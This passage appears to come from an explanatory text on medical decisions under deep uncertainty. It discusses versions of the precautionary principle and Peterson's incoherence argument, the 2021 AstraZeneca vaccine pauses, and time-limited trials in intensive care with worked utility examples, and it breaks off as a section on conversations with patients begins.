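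Defenders of verbal methods answer that reasoning in words can be rigorous. Hansson and Gertrude Hirsch Hadorn, writing in Integration and Implementation Insights (2017), recommend tools from argument analysis for decisions in which probabilities or values are undetermined. Analysts use them to examine how people have framed the options and whether their arguments are sound. They can find a missing option or a bad inference this way, which a calculation with the wrong options would not reveal, but they still cannot determine whether six months is a lot.

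One compromise, following Manski's approach to probabilities, is to ask the patient for a range instead of a score. In the simplified table, minimax regret selects surgery whenever u is above 0.5. A patient who cannot name a figure may still be sure that life without a natural voice is much closer to full health than to death, which puts u above 0.5 and settles the choice under that rule. Another patient may find the comparison meaningless. If a doctor presses him for a number, he will probably give one, but it may reflect the question more than his values. He would do better to rely on standards and retrospection.

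## Precautionary principles in treatment decisions

When nobody can supply probabilities or scores, doctors and regulators are often cautious. The precautionary principle, which developed in environmental policy from the 1970s, makes this caution a rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* attributes part of the principle's appeal to cases like asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of harm that came too late to prevent severe damage.

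A regulator worried about a new pesticide can usually keep things as they are by refusing it, but a doctor who withholds a drug leaves the patient with a disease that may do as much harm as the drug. Whether the precautionary principle can help the doctor depends on which version she uses.

### Three versions

The strong version tells people not to act until someone has shown that the action is safe.

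Resnik (2004), in *The precautionary principle and medical decision making*, defends a milder version: take reasonable measures to avoid threats that are serious and plausible. A threat is serious if the harm would be great or irreversible. It is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as an analogy with a similar drug, even if few people expect it to happen. Resnik judges whether a measure is reasonable partly by four tests, which in a treatment decision come to roughly this:

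- **Benefit against harm:** the measure should do more good than damage.
- **Realism:** it should rest on a realistic view of the threat.
- **Proportionality:** drastic measures are for grave threats.
- **Consistency:** similar threats should get similar responses.

Two doctors could apply all four tests honestly and still disagree. Dipyrone, a painkiller also known as metamizole, can cause a sudden and sometimes fatal loss of white blood cells. Prescrire International's *Sagas* (2025) recounts that Sweden withdrew the drug in 1975, reinstated it, and withdrew it for good in 1999, while the European Commission decided in late 2024 to keep it on the European market. Each of these decisions could count as a reasonable measure. But Resnik's version rules out waiting for proof before responding to a plausible threat, and taking drastic action against a far-fetched one.

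The philosopher Martin Peterson argues in *Should the precautionary principle guide our actions or our beliefs?* that precaution should guide beliefs instead of actions. In his view, someone assessing a danger should prefer a false positive (believing that a safe drug is dangerous) to a false negative (believing that a dangerous drug is safe). Scientists normally prefer false negatives, because later research builds on earlier findings and a false finding causes further mistakes. Risk assessments, however, are meant to protect people.

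Peterson also wants decision-makers to consider the views of all experts, including less prominent ones. He would permit a decision-maker to believe anything that at least some experts believe. Elkin (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, objects that this lets a decision-maker side with the most eminent expert and ignore the rest, which the principle was meant to prevent. If one expert gives a treatment a 0.3 probability of working and another gives it 0.9, Elkin would have the decision-maker keep both figures, much like the sets of probabilities described earlier.

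### A child with abdominal pain

The difference between acting and believing matters when, for example, a surgeon sees a five-year-old with abdominal pain who may have appendicitis. If she waits, the appendix could rupture, but if she operates, the child has an anaesthetic and a wound, possibly for nothing. Either course could, in rare cases, kill the child, so she cannot choose between them by the rule "avoid the dangerous option".

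Under the belief version, she should assume that the child has appendicitis until she can rule it out, because sending a child home with a missed appendicitis is usually worse than worrying about one who turns out to be well. That assumption gives her a reason to keep the child in hospital, repeat the examination and order an ultrasound, but it does not commit her to operating. *Balancing Between Negative Appendectomy and Complicated Appendicitis*, a review of suspected appendicitis in children, reports that ultrasound and CT scans have reduced both rupture rates and the number of unnecessary operations.

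The belief version of the precautionary principle becomes risky when a surgeon has to stop testing and decide. Suppose the benefit of operating on a child with appendicitis is five times the harm of operating on one without it. She should then operate only if the probability of appendicitis is above 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. If the evidence puts the probability at 10%, she should hold off. If she raises her estimate to 20% to be careful, she will operate, but only because she has counted the harm of a missed case twice, once in the threshold and again in her estimate. A precautionary belief is therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate than for calculating expected utility.

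### When waiting is dangerous too

The strong version works much worse for this child. Nobody can show that either operating or waiting is safe, so it forbids the surgeon to do either. Calling waiting "not acting" doesn't exempt it, because she is responsible for a patient she leaves untreated.

Ter Meulen (2005), in *The ethical basis of the precautionary principle in health care decision making*, concludes that the principle does not apply to health care. He takes it to forbid action without scientific proof that no harm will follow, whereas doctors have a duty to act for their patients' good. He considers prudence the central virtue of medicine, by which he means weighing benefits, burdens and harms while respecting autonomy and justice. This is a good argument against the strong version of the principle, but it has little force against Resnik's version, which also requires weighing. Ter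 Meulen still allows precaution a role in health care, provided it is not treated as an absolute principle.

Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, argues that the principle would prohibit most clinical trials, since a trial gives people a drug whose effects nobody fully knows. His example is the antibody TGN1412, which made six healthy volunteers critically ill in London in 2006. He thinks such accidents will happen again but that trials should continue, because there is no other way to learn whether a drug is safe and effective.

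Defenders answer that a drug's developer needs to show safety only to some agreed standard, not with certainty. That is fair, but it abandons the literal strong version of the principle. Peterson instead argues that the TGN1412 researchers should have believed the drug was dangerous until they had evidence that it was safe. They might then have treated one volunteer and watched for a reaction before treating the next. The trial would still have gone ahead, probably with far fewer casualties.

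People often confuse precaution with the older maxim "First, do no harm." Read literally, the maxim forbids all surgery, because an incision is an injury. *Do not harm*, a paper on conscientious objection, instead asks whether the doctor is aiming at the patient's health. A surgeon should refuse to remove a healthy man's appendix when he has no medical reason for wanting it out, but may remove an inflamed one despite the risks. The maxim covers both known and uncertain harms, but mainly those the doctor causes, while Resnik's version of the precautionary principle also covers harm from the disease. A surgeon who left a child's appendix untreated until it ruptured could claim to have done no harm, but she would have ignored a serious and plausible threat.

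### The incoherence argument

Peterson has a more general objection, which he first published as a theorem in 2006. He argues that no reasonable version of the principle can work as a rule for choosing between actions, because it conflicts with basic requirements of rational choice. The theorem requires only rankings of how likely and how desirable the outcomes are. It calls an outcome "fatal" if it is worse than some cut-off, wherever one sets it. The premises are:

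1. **Precaution.** If two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, prefer the other. (This does not apply to negligible chances.)
2. **The Archimedean condition.** If a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely acceptable one more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
3. **Dominance.** Never prefer an option to one that is at least as good in every state of the world.
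4. **Total order.** The decision-maker can compare any two options, and her preferences do not run in a circle.

Percentages make the conflict easier to see. Suppose a patient scores full recovery at 1, partial recovery at 0.8 and death at 0:

| Option | Full recovery | Partial recovery | Death | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.84 |
| Drug B | 40% | 55% | 5% | 0.84 |

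Drug B offers a lower chance of full recovery than drug A, and its lower death rate exactly compensates for that, so the patient is indifferent between them. The Archimedean condition requires that such a balance exist. But death is twice as likely with A. If that counts as "sufficiently more likely", the precaution premise requires her to prefer B, which contradicts her indifference. Peterson concludes that she should give up the precaution premise, since the other three premises are more fundamental.

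Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts the logic but attacks the premises in three ways.

He begins with how the argument handles uncertainty. Three of the four premises compare outcomes, so someone must be able to list the possible outcomes. Many advocates of precaution think it matters most when nobody can list them, as when industry began using chlorofluorocarbons without knowing that they would damage the ozone layer.

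He then rejects the Archimedean condition. Precaution rests on the idea that some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary benefit can make up for them, but under the condition something can. Anyone who accepts precaution will therefore reject the condition, without contradicting herself.

Finally, he criticizes the precaution premise, which in Peterson's formal statement depends only on the most likely route to a fatal outcome. Suppose a nuclear plant is leaking and there are two ways to repair it, with these illustrative percentages. The first repair could kill the team in one scenario, which has a 10% chance. The second could kill them in eight scenarios, each with a 4% chance, for a total of 32%. Peterson's premise favors the second repair because 4% is less than 10%, although no cautious person would choose it.

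Peterson replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017) that he could answer all three objections. In the leak case, he thought it better to merge the eight scenarios into one, which reverses the recommendation. Boyer-Kassem responded in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017) that Peterson had given no general reason for merging some scenarios and not others. He added that the theorem only shows where precaution differs from cost-benefit analysis, and that whether to accept the Archimedean condition is a question about values, not rationality.

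Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, has since proved a stronger result. It requires neither dominance nor total order, and it allows for outcomes that people cannot compare. It uses the total likelihood of the catastrophe, so the leak example does not affect it. Instead of the Archimedean condition, Stewart assumes only that, for at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, it is acceptable to choose the one more likely to end in catastrophe. A defender of precaution as a strict rule must now deny that any such pair exists.

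Many of the people in the larynx studies would accept a lower chance of survival to keep their voice, and few doctors would call them irrational. Others would not accept any reduction in that chance, and the theorem does not show that they are confused. A patient may therefore put survival first in her own case, but a doctor has no good reason to impose that ranking on every patient as a precaution.

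### Precaution and maximin

Some philosophers interpret precaution as the worst-case rule, maximin. Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, would use it only when four conditions hold. Probabilities must be unavailable or very unreliable, the threatened outcomes must be realistic, the rejected options must have unacceptable worst outcomes, and the decision-maker must care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.

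KJ's case met the first condition. His drug was a gene-based treatment for a rare disease, and *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* lists both types among those whose risks drug-safety officials often cannot quantify. But the case failed the last condition, because standard care could not guarantee an outcome his parents would have been content with. Such a guarantee is commonly missing in serious illness. Gardiner's conditions are more likely to hold for a healthy person considering a preventive drug, because she already has good health to protect. Yet *The precautionary principle in preventive actions* reports that people rarely or never apply the principle to preventive measures that can seriously harm patients.

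Stewart suggests using precaution only as a second step. The doctor first keeps only the options that have the highest expected utility under at least one of the probabilities she considers possible. From these, she chooses the option with the highest minimum expected utility. In the sore throat example, treating and withholding antibiotics are each best at one end of the probability range, so she keeps both. The minimum expected utility is 0.78 for treating and 0.64 for withholding, so she treats. This rule never selects a treatment merely because it is safe, but the doctor needs a believable range of probabilities to apply it.

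### The AstraZeneca pauses

In early 2021, European countries were vaccinating people against COVID-19 with a vaccine from Oxford University and the company AstraZeneca. Reports then came in of blood clots in people who had recently received it. The figures reached the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, in stages:

| EMA statement | Reported cases | Approximate number of recipients |
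|---|---|---|
| Reports up to 10 March | 30 clotting events, mostly in veins | 5 million (European Economic Area) |
| 18 March | 18 clots in veins that drain the brain; 7 cases of clots in multiple vessels | 20 million (with the UK) |
| April | 62 clots in veins that drain the brain; 24 in abdominal veins; 18 deaths in all | 25 million (with the UK) |

*The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* reports that the EMA found the first figure no higher than in the general population, and that the World Health Organization advised countries to continue. By 16 March, however, 17 EU states, including France, Germany, Italy and Denmark, had suspended the vaccine, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*.

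The total number of clots was unremarkable, but some were of a very unusual kind and occurred with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. In its statement of 18 March, reproduced in the Cyprus Press and Information Office's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021), the EMA said a causal link was unproven but possible and concluded that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks. The next day, a group from the University of Greifswald proposed a mechanism in which some recipients form antibodies that activate their platelets, as *Safety of ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccine* describes.

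Most countries resumed vaccination after about a week. The April figures come from an EMA notice in Europaudvalget's *Orienteringsbrev vedr. Covid-19-vaccinen fra AstraZeneca* (2021), a briefing for the Danish parliament's European Affairs Committee. Many countries then limited the vaccine to certain age groups, and *Vaccine Development against COVID-19* notes that Denmark stopped using it entirely.

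The strong version seems to support the suspensions because nobody had shown that the vaccine did not cause these clots, but nobody had shown that a pause was safe either. Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021), in *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2...*, used an epidemic model to make rough estimates for France and Italy. According to the University of Reading's *Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine delays could cause thousands of additional deaths*, they found that with no substitute vaccine, a one-week pause would lead to almost 800 additional deaths in Italy and 160 in France, and a one-month pause to about 3,000 and 700. These deaths far outnumbered those from clots, even under worst-case assumptions about the side effect.

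The 18 reported deaths among 25 million recipients come to about 0.7 per million. Most of the reports were voluntary, so some cases must have gone unreported, but if regulators had heard of only one death in ten, the figure would still be about seven per million. If vaccination later resumes on the same terms, a pause only postpones such deaths, unless doctors use the time to learn who is at risk or how to treat the clots.

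The estimates of lives lost to the pause depend heavily on the model. A country with few infections, or with enough of another vaccine, would have lost far fewer lives by pausing, and might reasonably have stopped using this one. The argument for a short pause was also stronger in mid-March than the later figures suggest, because the 25 unusual cases might have been the first of many. For this reason, Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues (2022) treat known and unknown risks as separate ethical questions in *Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic*, but they argue that policy must also consider the vaccine's benefits.

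There is little sign that pausing vaccination reassured the public that regulators took safety seriously. In a YouGov poll from 12 to 18 March, people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy were more likely to call the vaccine unsafe than safe, unlike in earlier surveys. The poll cannot separate the effect of the pauses from that of the news about clots.

Under Resnik's version of the precautionary principle, COVID-19 and the clots were both serious and plausible threats, the clots especially once a mechanism had been proposed. Suspending the vaccine completely where infection was widespread and no substitute was available probably fails the test of benefit against harm. Warning recipients about symptoms passes more easily. An age limit could also pass, but only with evidence about which groups were at risk. The EMA's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine* shows that in late March the agency had not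 identified age or sex as a risk factor.

Peterson's belief version does surprisingly well. Regulators would have assumed that the vaccine caused every one of the unusual clots and compared that harm with the harm of stopping vaccination. Faranda and colleagues made a similar worst-case calculation, which favoured continuing. Regulators would also have had to be equally pessimistic about the pause, since wrongly believing that a delay is harmless is also a false negative.

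### Questions to answer before invoking precaution

*Pandemics and the precautionary principle* proposes that anyone applying the principle should first specify the threat, the uncertainty, the action, whether the action is proportionate, who is responsible, and when to revise it. For a clinician, this suggests the following questions:

1. **What exactly is the threat, and what makes it plausible?** "Something might go wrong" applies to every option. A mechanism, a similar drug that caused harm, or an unusual cluster of cases is a better reason.
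2. **What harm could the precaution do?** The clinician should require the same standard of evidence for this harm as for the harm she fears from the treatment.
3. **Could the patient accept what happens without the treatment?** If not, avoiding the treatment's worst outcome may not protect the patient at all.
4. **Has caution already entered the decision?** It may be in the probability, the treatment threshold or the patient's minimum standards, and it should count only once.
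5. **Would a smaller measure do?** The clinician might order a scan, give a lower dose, or explain which symptoms should bring the patient back.
6. **What finding would end the precaution, and who will look for it?** Without an answer, a temporary pause can become permanent even though nobody has decided that it should.

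## Starting treatment with a date for review

A treatment that doctors begin without knowing whether it will help needs a finding that would lead them to stop and someone to look for that finding, just as a temporary precaution does. The need is most obvious in intensive care. When a patient arrives who can no longer breathe unaided, the team can either put her on a ventilator or keep her comfortable while she dies. Nobody can yet tell whether she would recover on the ventilator, and without it she will die before anyone can find out.

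A time-limited trial is an agreement to give life-sustaining treatment for a set period and then decide again. Despite the name, it is not a research study. *Time-Limited Trials in Intensive Care Medicine* (Rußwurm, 2025) traces the idea to an American presidential commission on medical ethics. The commission argued in 1983 that doctors can safely rule out a benefit only after trying the treatment and seeing it fail.

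Kruser, Ashana and colleagues (2024) give the standard description of the procedure in *Defining the Time-limited Trial for Patients with Critical Illness*, a report for the American Thoracic Society. They surveyed 100 people with experience of such trials, mostly physicians, and settled on 16 essential steps in four phases: consider, plan, support and reassess. Doctors in any intensive care unit monitor whether a treatment is working, but in a time-limited trial they also present the plan to the patient or surrogate, who can accept it, decline it or ask for changes.

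### The four phases

The team first considers whether a trial suits the patient. Some clinicians reserve trials for when they are nearly certain the patient will die, to lead the family gently towards that conclusion. Kruser and colleagues reject this as too narrow and would offer a trial when the outcome is uncertain. The trial can cover a single treatment, such as a ventilator, or everything the unit can provide. They see no need to consult an ethics committee routinely.

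The team and the family then agree on a goal, how long to try the treatment, which signs will show whether it is working, and what to do after each result. Survey respondents rated who should decide these things on a scale from 1 (clinicians alone) to 9 (the patient or surrogate alone). The average rating was 2.9 for the signs, 3.8 for the length and 6.3 for what counts as an acceptable recovery. This division makes sense because doctors know how quickly a failing lung can improve, while only the patient knows whether she would accept life in a nursing home. A patient can still limit the length, for instance by refusing more than three days on a ventilator.

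For a woman of 79 with severe pneumonia, whose goal is to go home and be able to talk with her family, a seven-day plan might look like this:

| Result | Signs | What the team and family expect to do |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Off the drugs that raise her blood pressure; awake and responding; needs less help from the ventilator | Continue towards recovery |
| No clear change | Still on the same drugs and the same ventilator settings | Meet to choose between comfort care and a single extension |
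| Worsening | Her kidneys fail, or she needs much more support | Meet at once, and probably change to comfort care |

In *The ICU Care Plan*, Mortenson, McCartney and colleagues (2025) worked with 28 older adults, surrogates and intensive-care physicians to design a one-page paper form with the same three results. All the physicians said they would use it, though one wanted to see evidence of its effects first.

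During the support phase, the team gives the treatment in full and makes sure everyone caring for the patient knows the plan. If a major change occurs, the doctors tell the family and revise the plan. They do not report every small rise and fall in the patient's blood pressure, because families can easily mistake these for signs of recovery or decline.

At the agreed time, the team and the family compare the patient's condition with the signs they chose and decide whether to continue, change to comfort care or extend the trial. National guidance differs on the middle row of the table. The American report allows an extension without calling it exceptional. The German intensive-care societies' recommendations, *Zeitlich begrenzter Therapieversuch („time-limited trial“, TLT) auf der Intensivstation* (Jöbges, Seidlein and colleagues, 2024), are stricter. They count a lack of change as a deterioration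 and permit a second trial only in exceptional cases, never because people cannot decide.

### What the review is worth

Suppose the woman's illness is either recoverable or unrecoverable, and nobody can say how likely each is. Comfort care scores 0 in either case. If she can recover, open-ended treatment returns her to a life she would accept, which scores 10. If she cannot, she dies after four weeks of intensive care. Each of those weeks scores −1.5 for discomfort and lost time with her family, for a total of −6.

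A patient who cannot recover loses only one of those weeks to a one-week trial, so the trial scores −1.5 in that case. If the patient can recover, it scores 9 instead of 10, because the review will sometimes stop treatment for someone who would have recovered slowly.

| Option | Recoverable | Unrecoverable | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Open-ended treatment | 10 | −6 | −6 | 6 |
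| One-week trial | 9 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

The trial isn't the best option in either state, but its largest regret is by far the smallest of any option. Maximin still selects comfort care, and would do so even if a week in intensive care lowered her score by only a hundredth of a point, because any burden puts treatment's worst outcome below 0. Maximin could suit a patient who dreads dying among machines more than anything else, but it seems far too cautious for most people who come to a hospital hoping to live.

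A rough probability may make these rules unnecessary. With these scores, the trial has the highest expected utility for any chance of recovery between about 14% and 82%, so doctors who can only narrow the chance to between 20% and 70% should offer it. Without the trial, that range would not settle the choice between comfort care and open-ended treatment, because the threshold for that choice, 37.5%, falls inside it.

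Treating first and reviewing later keeps both options open for a while, because the team can stop the ventilator and move to comfort care. If they begin with comfort care, the patient may die before they can reconsider. The advantage of treating first disappears if nobody would stop the ventilator at the review, or if the patient's condition after a week is a poor guide to her prospects.

Donaldson (2021), in *Harming patients by provision of intensive care treatment*, objects to offering trials to patients with a low chance of survival, because most patients find intensive care very unpleasant and those who die there lose the chance of a good death. The scores above support this objection when the chance of recovery is reliably below 14%, and Rußwurm agrees that trials are of no value to patients with a dismal prognosis. But doctors' estimates can be badly wrong. Rußwurm cites a British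 study of intensive-care patients with obstructive lung disease in which clinicians put the chance of survival at 10%, but 40% survived. In the example, a doctor relying on the 10% estimate would favour comfort care, even though a 40% chance clearly favours a trial.

### When the review misleads

The trial's score of 9 depends on an accurate review. A recoverable patient whose treatment stops too early has the burden of a week in intensive care and then dies, so she scores −1.5 instead of 10. If this happens to about 9% of recoverable patients, their average score is 9.

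If more recoverable patients lose their chance this way, the average falls. Once it is below 4, the trial's largest regret is above 6, and open-ended treatment becomes the better choice under minimax regret. This would require the review to be wrong for more than half of the recoverable patients, which is unlikely on day seven of a pneumonia but could happen on day two of an illness from which people take weeks to recover.

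Holding the review later reduces such mistakes, but unrecoverable patients lose another 1.5 points for each week of delay. Suppose a second week would raise the trial's score in the recoverable state from 6 to 8.5. The largest regret then falls from 4 to 3, so waiting is worthwhile. If the second week would raise the score only from 9 to 9.5, the largest regret doubles from 1.5 to 3.

The right length for a trial of intensive care depends on how fast the prognosis becomes clear. Rußwurm found five studies showing that uncertainty shrinks as patients spend longer in intensive care. For patients with advanced solid tumours, one study found that the best trial length was four days. Another, of cancer patients in intensive care, suggested reconsidering the goal of treatment on day six. In patients over 80, predictions improved until day seven and then levelled off, with about 30% of the uncertainty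 remaining. Most experts recommend about a week, but he found no strong evidence for any particular length.

*When and for Whom Does Intensive Care Unit Admission Change the Prognosis*, a 2025 review, suggests a trial of intensive care lasting one to four days for solid tumours with a poor outlook, and up to eight to twelve days for blood cancers or less severe acute illness.

These studies share a problem. In the research behind the day-six proposal, patients whose organ failure had worsened after day five usually died. But *Consensus statement for cancer patients requiring intensive care support* points out that doctors had limited treatment for almost all the patients who died after that day, so nobody knows how they would have done with full treatment. If doctors stop treating patients who show a certain sign, those patients will die, and the sign will seem to predict death accurately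 even if some of them could have recovered. A larger study of the same kind would repeat the error. This is an identification problem, like the missing outcomes discussed earlier, and solving it would require continuing to treat some patients with the sign.

### The evidence on patients and families

Rußwurm found 19 empirical studies of time-limited trials, but only one that prospectively tested what happens when a hospital introduces them. Chang, Neville and colleagues ran that study, *Evaluation of Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses* (2021), at three public hospitals in Los Angeles County. They trained doctors to use time-limited trials as their usual approach for critically ill patients whom the doctors judged less likely to benefit from aggressive treatment. The training took four to six weeks and included practice meetings with actors playing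 relatives. The researchers then compared 113 patients from the four months before the training with 96 from the four months after it.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose families had a formal meeting | 60% | 96% |
| Median day of the first meeting | 5.5 | 1 |
| Observed meetings that named signs of improvement | 21% | 88% |
| Median stay in intensive care | 8.7 days | 7.4 days |
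| Patients on a ventilator | 86% | 73% |
| Deaths in hospital | 58.4% | 58.3% |
| Family satisfaction (out of 100) | 83.4 | 84.8 |

The clearest improvement was in the meetings. The median stay fell from 10.1 to 7.4 days among patients who died but barely changed among survivors. This pattern is consistent with trials sparing dying patients some treatment without causing other patients to die.

The study is too small to support Rußwurm's suggestion that trials can identify the patients who will not benefit from further treatment. With about a hundred patients in each period, the nearly identical death rates are compatible with a true difference of roughly 13 percentage points in either direction. Even if the true rates were equal, some patients could have died because treatment stopped too soon while others lived because they avoided its complications.

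The study had no control group treated at the same time, so it also cannot show that the training caused the shorter stays. Other things may have changed at the hospitals, and doctors may have selected somewhat different patients in the second period, when fewer patients had shock, for example (18% against 29%). Chang and colleagues still found stays about 25% shorter after adjusting for diagnosis and severity, but they could not adjust for differences they had not measured. Stays also dropped abruptly when the second period began, which makes a gradual trend a less likely explanation.

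Even if the training did shorten stays, the review date may not have been the reason. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that meeting families on the first day instead of the fifth or sixth might have had the same effect by itself. Fewer patients went on a ventilator, so part of the change may have come from decisions not to start treatment. We can learn little from the satisfaction scores, since only 42% of the families asked completed the survey.

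A randomised comparison would deal with some of these problems. *Study protocol for a randomized controlled trial* (Hashimoto, Putman and colleagues, 2024) describes one for seriously ill older adults who enter intensive care from an emergency department. It tests a structured conversation in which clinicians and patients or surrogates plan a time-limited trial. The registry entry, Mass General Brigham's *Time-limited Trials in the Emergency Department*, lists the study as active but not recruiting. PAIR Center's *Optimizing Time-limited Trials of Mechanical Ventilation in Acute Respiratory Failure* reports that researchers are also observing how time-limited trials work in practice at five American hospitals, and that they presented their first findings at a 2026 conference. That study can show where time-limited trials go wrong, but not whether patients do better with them.

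It is unclear how often doctors use time-limited trials. Surveys in Rußwurm's review estimated that doctors use them for 8% to 25% of intensive-care patients, and Moy, Law and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Use of Time-Limited Trials in Patients With Acute Respiratory Failure*, counted 36 trials among 176 patients on ventilators at one American hospital. Yet *Characterizing the Documentation of Time-Limited Trials in Goals of Care Notes* found a trial in only 69 of 5,475 notes about patients' goals, and in about 2% of the notes for patients who had been in intensive care. The hospitals differ, but many doctors probably agree on a trial with the family without writing it down.

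### How trials go wrong

An unwritten plan is likely to fail when the staff change. The doctor who made the agreement may be off duty by the review date, and her replacement may not know about it or may disagree with it. Kruser, Nadig and colleagues (2023), in *Time-limited trials for patients with critical illness*, name constant staff rotation as one of the barriers to these trials, and found that hospitals often implement them incompletely. The people who helped design the paper form thought it would help because a new doctor could quickly see what the family had agreed to. Nobody has settled how far that doctor should be free to reopen the plan.

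A trial can also fail because the signs are vague. If the plan is only to "see how she does", a daughter who saw her mother's eyes open and a doctor who saw the mother's kidneys fail can both believe that the week proved them right. *Communicating About Time-Limited Trials* (2022) warns that poorly defined trials can lead to conflict and to more treatment that does no good. Neitzke, Burchardi and colleagues (2018), in *Limits to the appropriateness of intensive care*, recommend a goal the patient could realistically reach in the time allowed, such as better heart function within a week. Otherwise, they write, the decision may drift "from one elusive hope to another".

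Repeated extensions have the same result as open-ended treatment. In the example, each extra week lowers the score of a patient who cannot recover by 1.5 points, so three extensions bring it to −6. An extension is easier to justify if the team can name a sign that could still appear and set a new date to check for it, rather than just agreeing to "a few more days."

Some families have the opposite problem and feel that they have promised to stop. Kruser and colleagues say that a trial should not be binding or coercive, but they cite a study in which clinicians saw surrogates who asked for an extension as a barrier to success. A surrogate who agreed to a seven-day trial in the first frightening hours is still entitled to reconsider on the seventh day. The wording can add to the pressure, because "limited" may sound like inferior care and "trial" like an experiment. These problems are probably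 worse for families from racial and ethnic minorities, since American studies have found that intensive-care clinicians communicate less, and less well, with them.

### A divided family

Even a well-run trial may leave people in disagreement. In *Ethical analysis on time-limited trials in critical care* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*), Ten and Tsai (2026) list conflicting preferences among the problems that still need work. Their accompanying essay, *Between doing everything or letting go*, illustrates this with a case composed from several real ones.

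Sudden inflammation of the heart muscle stopped a young man's heart. Doctors restarted it, but he had seizures, and his brainstem reflexes were weakening. His father wanted the doctors to keep treating him as long as they could. His mother thought he would not want to go on suffering if he had no realistic chance of recovering, and his wife could not decide. They agreed to a trial of treatment.

After a week he had made no meaningful neurological recovery. His parents gradually accepted comfort care, but his wife did not see how it could be right. She said he had always talked about their future, and asked, "How can stopping treatment respect what he would have wanted?" The team kept meeting with the family, and the conversations turned to grief and preparing for his death.

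Ten and Tsai deny that the trial failed, because its purpose was to let people voice and examine their disagreement, not to force them to agree. That seems fair, but the case also shows the limits of the method. The week gave the family better evidence about his brain, which was enough to change his parents' minds. But his wife could not learn from that evidence how he would have weighed a tiny chance of recovery against a longer death. More days of treatment would not have answered that question either, although a short delay might still have been kind to her if he was not suffering.

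The law may limit how long such a disagreement can last. According to Neitzke and colleagues, doctors in Germany do not need a surrogate's consent to end treatment once survival appears impossible, though they should try to obtain it.

### Stopping treatment and never starting it

His wife might have found it easier if the doctors had never started treatment. A doctor who expects this reaction may hesitate to start, and the patient then loses the chance that a trial of the treatment would have given him.

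Most bioethicists hold that withdrawing a treatment and withholding it are morally equivalent if the patient's prospects and wishes are the same. The two can be hard to tell apart. Patients receive dialysis in sessions, for example, so a doctor who ends it after the third could describe this as withdrawing dialysis or as withholding the fourth session. The law in most Australian jurisdictions also treats them as equivalent, and *Culture, ethics and clinical practice for intensivists managing end of life care* explains that this lets doctors there try a treatment without fearing that they will be unable to stop.

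In *Swedish Intensive Care Physicians' Attitudes Towards Withholding or Withdrawing Life‐Sustaining Treatment*, a survey about critically ill children, 89% of physicians saw no ethical difference between withholding and withdrawing treatment. But stopping treatment can feel worse than not starting it. *Palliative care in the intensive care unit*, a Brazilian review, attributes this feeling to psychology and culture, and says it leads doctors in Brazil to continue treatments that are out of proportion to their benefit.

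The public is less consistent. In an experiment with 1,067 people, *Withdrawing versus Withholding Treatments in Medical Reimbursement Decisions* found more support for rationing a treatment by withholding it than by withdrawing it. A later study, *Nuanced Public Support for Rationing Treatments by Withdrawing and Withholding*, found that people thought withholding was worse in four of eleven circumstances and withdrawing worse in two. The later study suggests that people may value the chance to find out whether a treatment works. Both studies asked about treatments that a health system will not pay for, so they are only indirect evidence about families making decisions at a bedside.

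The 1983 commission went further than equivalence and argued that stopping a treatment that has failed is easier to justify than never trying it. The two positions are compatible because equivalence concerns patients with the same prognosis, whereas the commission compared what doctors know before and after trying a treatment.

*We have all the time in the world* (2024), an article on law and ethics, proposes that doctors offer every continuous treatment, including ventilators, dialysis and chemotherapy, only for a limited time. Continuing would then require a decision, just as stopping does now, and families might be less likely to see the end of treatment as abandonment. This is a sensible default for patients with uncertain prospects. It is less attractive for a patient who will very probably recover, because a review gives her something to worry about and carries a small risk of stopping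 treatment too soon. In the example, open-ended treatment was better when the chance of recovery was above 82%.

Stopping also causes distress, which the example can include. If stopping took a further two points from an unrecoverable patient's score, the trial would score −3.5 in that state, and its largest regret would still be the smallest of the options. Open-ended treatment would do better under that rule only if stopping took more than 4.5 points. A more serious worry is that the team will find stopping so hard that it never stops. A doctor who foresees this should settle the date, the signs and who will call the meeting before she starts the ventilator.

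## Reaching a decision with patients and families

Before starting the ventilator, the doctor has to agree on the goal, the signs to watch for and the review date, usually with a patient who can barely speak or a family that has just arrived. Other choices under deep uncertainty also end in a conversation with the patient or family, and it matters more than it would if reliable probabilities were available.

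If doctors knew the exact survival rates for two treatments, and only survival mattered, almost any patient would choose the one with the higher rate. For treatments A and B in the discussion of decision rules, the evidence gave only overlapping ranges, and Hurwicz's rule favoured A for very cautious patients and B for the rest. A cautious patient and a bolder one may therefore choose differently on the same evidence, and a doctor cannot use medical knowledge to determine which of them is right.

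The choice therefore depends on the patient's attitude to unknown odds and on how good or bad each outcome would be for her. She usually knows more about both than the doctor does, and she has to live with the result. Her attitude to unknown odds stops mattering only when the ranges no longer overlap.

### The steps of the conversation

Sommovilla, Kopecky and Campbell (2019) compare a good conversation to an operation, because both need a plan, an order of steps and the right tools. They consider it essential to respond to a patient's emotion after bad news before discussing treatment. The team should also agree beforehand on which treatments it will offer. The doctor can then proceed roughly as follows:

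1. Say what is unknown, and why. "Nobody has studied this drug in people with failing kidneys" is more useful than "every treatment has risks", because the patient can then ask whether a test, a second opinion or a few weeks' wait would help.
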